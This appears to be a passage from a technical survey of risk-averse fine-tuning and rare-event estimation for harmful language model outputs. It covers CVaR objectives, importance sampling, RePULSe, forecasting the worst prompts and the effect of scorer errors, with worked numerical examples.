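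The nested CVaR can differ from the CVaR of whole completions even when the harm scores have the same distribution. Suppose two models each write a completion with a harm score of 10 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. At α = 0.5, both have a CVaR of 5. In the first model, the opening token determines the score, and the nested CVaR is also 5. In the second, the opening token is risky half the time, and a risky opening leads to harm half the time. The CVaR after a risky opening is therefore 10. Since half of all openings are risky, the nested CVaR is also 10.

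A nested measure depends on when during generation a harmful answer becomes certain, though this timing matters little to the reader. Its tail level is also hard to interpret because the weights from successive tokens can multiply.

Nesting is attractive because it lets the usual step-by-step methods of reinforcement learning work. Chow and colleagues explain that with an ordinary CVaR limit, the best action can depend on the cost accumulated so far, so the policy has to keep track of it. This is less of a problem for a language model, which already conditions each token on everything it has written. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) offers a third option, limiting the CVaR of violations at single time steps without nesting.

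In practice, Zhang and colleagues first train a model to be helpful and then retrain it on comparisons of harmlessness. The retraining loss sums a risk measure computed at each token, so the weights don't multiply as they do in the nested definition. The measure applies to the log-ratio between the helpful model's token probabilities and the new model's, so it penalises uneven drift from the helpful model. It doesn't use a harm score, so any reduction in rare harmful outputs would have to come indirectly.

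One version of the method also drops the adjustable multiplier, which Zhang and colleagues consider too unstable with noisy language model evaluations. They use a large fixed multiplier and then average the weights of the helpful model and the safer model. The mixing ratio replaces the limit d, and the procedure doesn't check whether the final model meets a limit.

The method did well on R-Judge, a benchmark of 569 multi-turn interactions that tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour. A Llama-3-8B model trained with the CVaR version correctly identified 81 per cent of unsafe cases and 49 per cent of safe ones. A similar stepwise method without a risk measure identified 83 per cent of unsafe cases but only 23 per cent of safe ones. Replacing CVaR with an exponential risk measure gave almost the same overall score, so the result doesn't depend on CVaR in particular.

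Zhang and colleagues varied the CVaR parameter between 0.90, 0.93, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99. But they present the results only as two-dimensional maps of how well helpful and harmful text separate, and give no harm scores for any setting. Their main safety test has 83 prompts, so with one response to each, the worst 1 per cent would be less than a single response.

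## Finding and scoring outputs too rare for a training batch

Most of the fine-tuning experiments on language models averaged over the worst 10 per cent or more of completions. A catastrophic completion may occur once in 10,000 or less often. At that rate, the choice of tail level matters less than whether one ever appears in the training samples.

### How often a batch contains a rare output

If each completion has probability p of being catastrophic, a batch of N contains at least one catastrophic completion with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The last column below gives the expected number of catastrophic completions in RA-RLHF's whole film-review run, which had 194 batches of 128.

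| Frequency of the output | Batches of 512 that contain one | Completions needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Expected number in 24,832 completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 300 | 248 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 40% | 3,000 | 25 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 30,000 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 3 million | 0.02 |

Changing or mixing tail levels cannot add rare outputs to a batch. An output with a frequency of 1 in 10,000 is absent from 95 per cent of batches of 512 completions, and in those batches training at any tail level can only rank the same ordinary completions. Even when the output is present, a level of α below 1/512 doesn't help, alone or in a mixture, because its gradient is zero, as it was for model A at α = 0.001.

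Outputs this rare do occur in models that look safe. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tests five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next token, it answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, 74 per cent of the requests produced at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent. The order of the models also changed with the number of samples. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with more than 1,000 it gave them to more.

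### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws completions from a different model, the proposal q, which writes harmful text more often. It then corrects for the difference by weighting each completion by π(y | x)/q(y | x), the ratio of its probabilities under the two models. With h = 1 for a harmful completion and 0 otherwise, the estimated probability of harm is

$$\hat P=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}h(y_i)\,\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{q(y_i\mid x)},\qquad y_i\sim q$$

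The estimate is correct on average as long as q can produce every output that π can. Deo and Murthy estimate CVaR by multiplying each excess max(L − t, 0) in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula by the same weight.

Suppose a model writes two kinds of harmful completion, threats and dangerous instructions, each with probability 1 in 20,000. The total probability of a harmful completion is 1 in 10,000. A developer estimates this probability from 500 samples.

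| Source of the samples | Share that are threats | Share that are instructions | Standard error, relative to the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 447% |
| Good proposal | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 | 4.5% |
| Poor proposal | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100,000 | 707% |

With the good proposal, about 250 of the 500 samples are harmful, each with a weight of 0.0002, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001. Plain sampling would need 5 million completions for the same precision.

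The poor proposal writes harmful text just as often but gives worse estimates than using no proposal. In 99.5 per cent of runs it produces no instructions, and the estimate is about half the true value. In the other 0.5 per cent, one instruction with a weight of 5 makes the estimate about 100 times too high. A developer who runs it once will almost certainly see 250 harmful samples with equal weights and no sign of a problem.

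Drawing half the samples from the original model would cap every weight at 2. This would make the rare overestimates smaller but do little to help find the instructions. Angell and colleagues instead mix the two models' probabilities at each token. This gives a weaker guarantee because, with equal shares, the weight can double at every token and could in principle reach about a million after 20 tokens.

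The best proposal for CVaR picks completions in proportion to their original probability times their excess over the VaR. It therefore depends on the tail level and changes whenever the policy does.

### Tests of the estimates

Angell and colleagues build their proposals by steering. They compute the average difference between a model's activations on unsafe and safe examples, then add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. They switch back to the original model after a set number of tokens, because the weight stops changing from that point. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

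The estimates agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples per request while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison can't confirm much below 1 in 10,000, though some of the estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 in a trillion. It also leaves out requests for which plain sampling found no harm.

Rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful response. Phi-4's estimated chance of responding harmfully to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about 1 in a million, but the highest estimate among 25 rewordings of that request was 19 per cent. A developer looking for rare harm may therefore find more by varying the prompts than by sampling one prompt repeatedly.

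A later comparison is less favourable to proposals. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of a proposal. Their method generates many completions in parallel and groups the unfinished texts at intervals, first by the model's internal activations and later by harm score. It copies texts in small groups and discards some in large ones, adjusting their weights so that the final estimate stays correct on average. They tested it on a 33-million-parameter story model with a toxic output that occurs 1.24 times in 100,000, using 14,336 samples per run. The first row below is calculated from that frequency.

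| Method | Mean estimate per 100,000 | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that found nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1.24 | 2.9 | 84% |
| Learned proposal | 1.37 | 4.3 | 13% |
| Steered proposal of Angell and colleagues | 1.67 | 3.7 | 11% |
| Weighted ensemble, best version | 1.29 | 2.0 | 3% |

Estimates from both proposals varied more between runs than estimates from plain sampling would have, even though about 45 per cent of the proposals' samples were toxic. As in the worked example, a proposal can find plenty of harmful text but undersample some kinds of it. The weighted ensemble was better but still needed almost half as many samples as plain sampling. A version that grouped texts by harm score alone did worse than plain sampling. The published rates don't quite fit the stated 40 runs, since 2.9 per cent would be one run in 34.

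In another experiment, Liu, Didier and colleagues tuned each method to outputs with a toxicity score of at least 5, then reused the samples to estimate the probability of a score of at least 3. That probability is about seven times higher. Both proposals underestimated it by about 60 per cent, while the best weighted ensemble's estimate was within 2 per cent. So if a developer combines tail levels, a proposal built for the strictest one may not work well for the others.

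At still lower probabilities, estimates are often exactly zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied tiny models that produce a given token for between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion random inputs. Importance sampling often found no such input. An alternative that recombines parts of the models' internal activations avoided zero estimates but tended to overestimate. Their own method, which moves towards the rare activations in stages, was less biased. The best method depended on the penalty for underestimating. One standard measure penalises an estimate ten times too low almost five times as heavily as one ten times too high, and under that measure the method that overestimates could score best.

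### Training with a learned proposal

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* introduces RePULSe, which uses a proposal for training. It starts from the observation that ordinary reinforcement learning lowers a bad completion's probability directly only when the policy writes it, which happens less and less often as training succeeds. RePULSe therefore trains a second language model to write completions with low rewards. This proposal aims at the distribution

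$$\sigma(y\mid x)\propto\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{-k\,r(x,y)}$$

where a larger k concentrates it on the lowest rewards. The factor π keeps it close to text that the policy might actually write. Each training step works as follows:

1. The proposal writes several completions to each prompt.
2. The algorithm weights each one by its relative probability under σ divided by its probability under the proposal, and rescales the weights to add up to 1.
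3. The proposal takes a step towards σ.
4. The policy writes its own completions, and an optimiser updates it using both sets.

The policy moves in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(r-b)\nabla\log\pi\big]-c\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\big[\nabla\log\pi\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second makes the proposal's completions less likely, with strength c.

RePULSe uses k and c instead of a tail fraction. The second expectation equals the gradient of log E[e^(−kr)] under the policy, so the method in effect maximises average reward minus c times that logarithm. As long as bad outputs dominate E[e^(−kr)], halving their frequency improves this objective by the same amount whether they occur once in 100 completions or once in a million. Under CVaR at a fixed α, halving an output's frequency helps less the further that frequency falls below α.

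The RePULSe paper compares its method with two standard algorithms, with a version that penalises low rewards more heavily, and with a version that uses the policy as its own proposal. RePULSe needs two sets of samples per update, so it got half as many policy updates as the other methods to keep the number of samples equal.

Their first test used a small model, one prompt and outputs of two tokens, so they could calculate the total probability of a list of swear words exactly. The standard algorithms reduced this probability quickly and then stalled, while RePULSe kept reducing it to a much lower level. Average reward was almost identical. But there was no KL penalty, and the policies ended up writing phrases such as "member member", so this test doesn't show that RePULSe can make the same improvement in normal use without lowering average reward. With a KL penalty, once training has converged,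 reducing bad outputs further must lower average return, because a policy that reduced them without lowering it would already have been the best policy.

Two more realistic tests used a model with 135 million parameters, in batches of 250 completions, and one with 1 billion parameters, in batches of 80. A completion counted as bad if its reward fell below a threshold. The results appear only as graphs, but the CVaR levels were chosen to match the thresholds, so they indicate roughly how often completions were bad: 0.01 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 0.3 per cent for the larger. At those rates, about 2 per cent of the smaller model's batches and 21 per cent of the larger model's would contain a bad completion, so only the first test involved outputs that were rare relative to the batch size.

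RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average return and bad outputs in both tests, though with the smaller model it did so only where bad outputs were already least common. The evaluation drew 50,000 completions per run for the smaller model. If 1 in 10,000 completions is bad, each run yields about five bad ones and the ten runs yield about 50, which is enough to detect large differences but not small ones. Raising c too far lowered average return too much.

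The advantage also depended on training almost to convergence. With weaker KL penalties, the other methods did much better because they had made twice as many updates. A more important limit for catastrophic outputs is that the proposal learns from the bad completions it happens to generate, so it may have little to learn from if the model is already fairly safe. Starting from a steered model, as Angell and colleagues do, might help.

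Wang, De Santi and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning* that, with a KL penalty, one can calculate the best policy's VaR before training from a stored pool of the starting model's outputs, instead of estimating it from each batch. The same pool could be used for several tail levels. They tested this on images and molecules, not text. If harmful outputs occur once in 10,000, a pool of 100,000 would still contain only about ten.

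### Forecasts from a small set of prompts

Extrapolating from test prompts can suggest how likely the worst prompt after release will be to produce a given behaviour, without finding that prompt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each test prompt's probability p of producing the behaviour. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest values of −log(−log p) against the logarithm of the number of prompts needed to see a value that high.

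For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. This tenfold increase in prompts shrinks the exponent by a third. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the forecast for p is 10^(−2.7), or about 0.2 per cent, for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 1.7 per cent for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast for 90,000. They were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts.

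The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent, the remaining 28 per cent must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Most of the experiments also used the probability of one specific harmful answer, or of a keyword in it, as a stand-in for harm in general. The method also relies on users sending the same kinds of prompt as the developer tested.

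Angell and colleagues replaced those stand-ins with their estimates of the probability of any harmful response. They used 30 per cent of a set of reworded requests to predict the worst prompts in the other 70 per cent, with good accuracy. This was an easier test, because the larger group was only about twice the size of the smaller one and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups.

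### Errors in the score

All these methods rely on a scorer to detect harm, and its mistakes matter more as harm becomes rarer. Suppose a scorer flags 90 per cent of harmful completions and 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. If 1 completion in 100 is harmful, about 10 per cent of the flagged completions are harmless. If 1 in 10,000 is harmful, about 92 per cent of the flagged completions are harmless, and tail training would then mostly steer the policy away from harmless text. The harmful completions that the scorer misses never enter the tail, and they may become more common as the policy moves away from the ones it flags.

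Searching for low-scoring outputs also turns up more harmless ones that the scorer wrongly flags. RePULSe's proposal wrote harmful text in response to harmful prompts, but tended towards nonsense on ordinary ones. The researchers set their thresholds low to exclude most of the nonsense, and accepted that this would miss some harmful text. Scoring errors also limit how small a probability can be usefully estimated. An estimate of 1 in a million means little if the scorer wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 harmless completions.

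Stricter levels magnify scoring errors too. If every completion should score 0 but the scorer gives one in 1,000 a score of 100, CVaR rises by 2 at α = 0.05 and by 10 at α = 0.01. Averaging CVaR over the five levels from 0.01 to 0.05 gives a rise of about 4.6.

The bound in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, mentioned earlier, is a theorem about a learner that infers rewards from human comparisons, some of which an adversary has reversed. For K comparisons, of which at most C are wrong, the total shortfall is at most of order

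$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}}+\frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha}$$

where d is the number of features that determine the reward and κ describes how clearly the comparisons reflect differences in reward. With 10,000 comparisons, 1 per cent of them wrong, the second term, which comes from the wrong comparisons, is about 3 times the first at α = 0.10 and 10 times at α = 0.01, leaving aside constants and logarithms.

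This theorem requires a reward that is linear in known features, a known limit on the number of wrong comparisons and an exact solution to the planning problem at every step. Fine-tuning a language model satisfies none of these conditions. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the damage, so the actual damage could grow more slowly than that limit as α shrinks.

The same paper's experiments used a synthetic problem with two steps, nine possible policies and four outcomes. With 20 wrong comparisons out of 6,000, giving less weight to comparisons in poorly understood directions cut the total shortfall from about 5,400 to 2,650. A learner that ignored the possibility of errors sometimes did better than either, though without a valid guarantee. Every experiment used α = 0.2, so none tested how the damage depends on the tail level.
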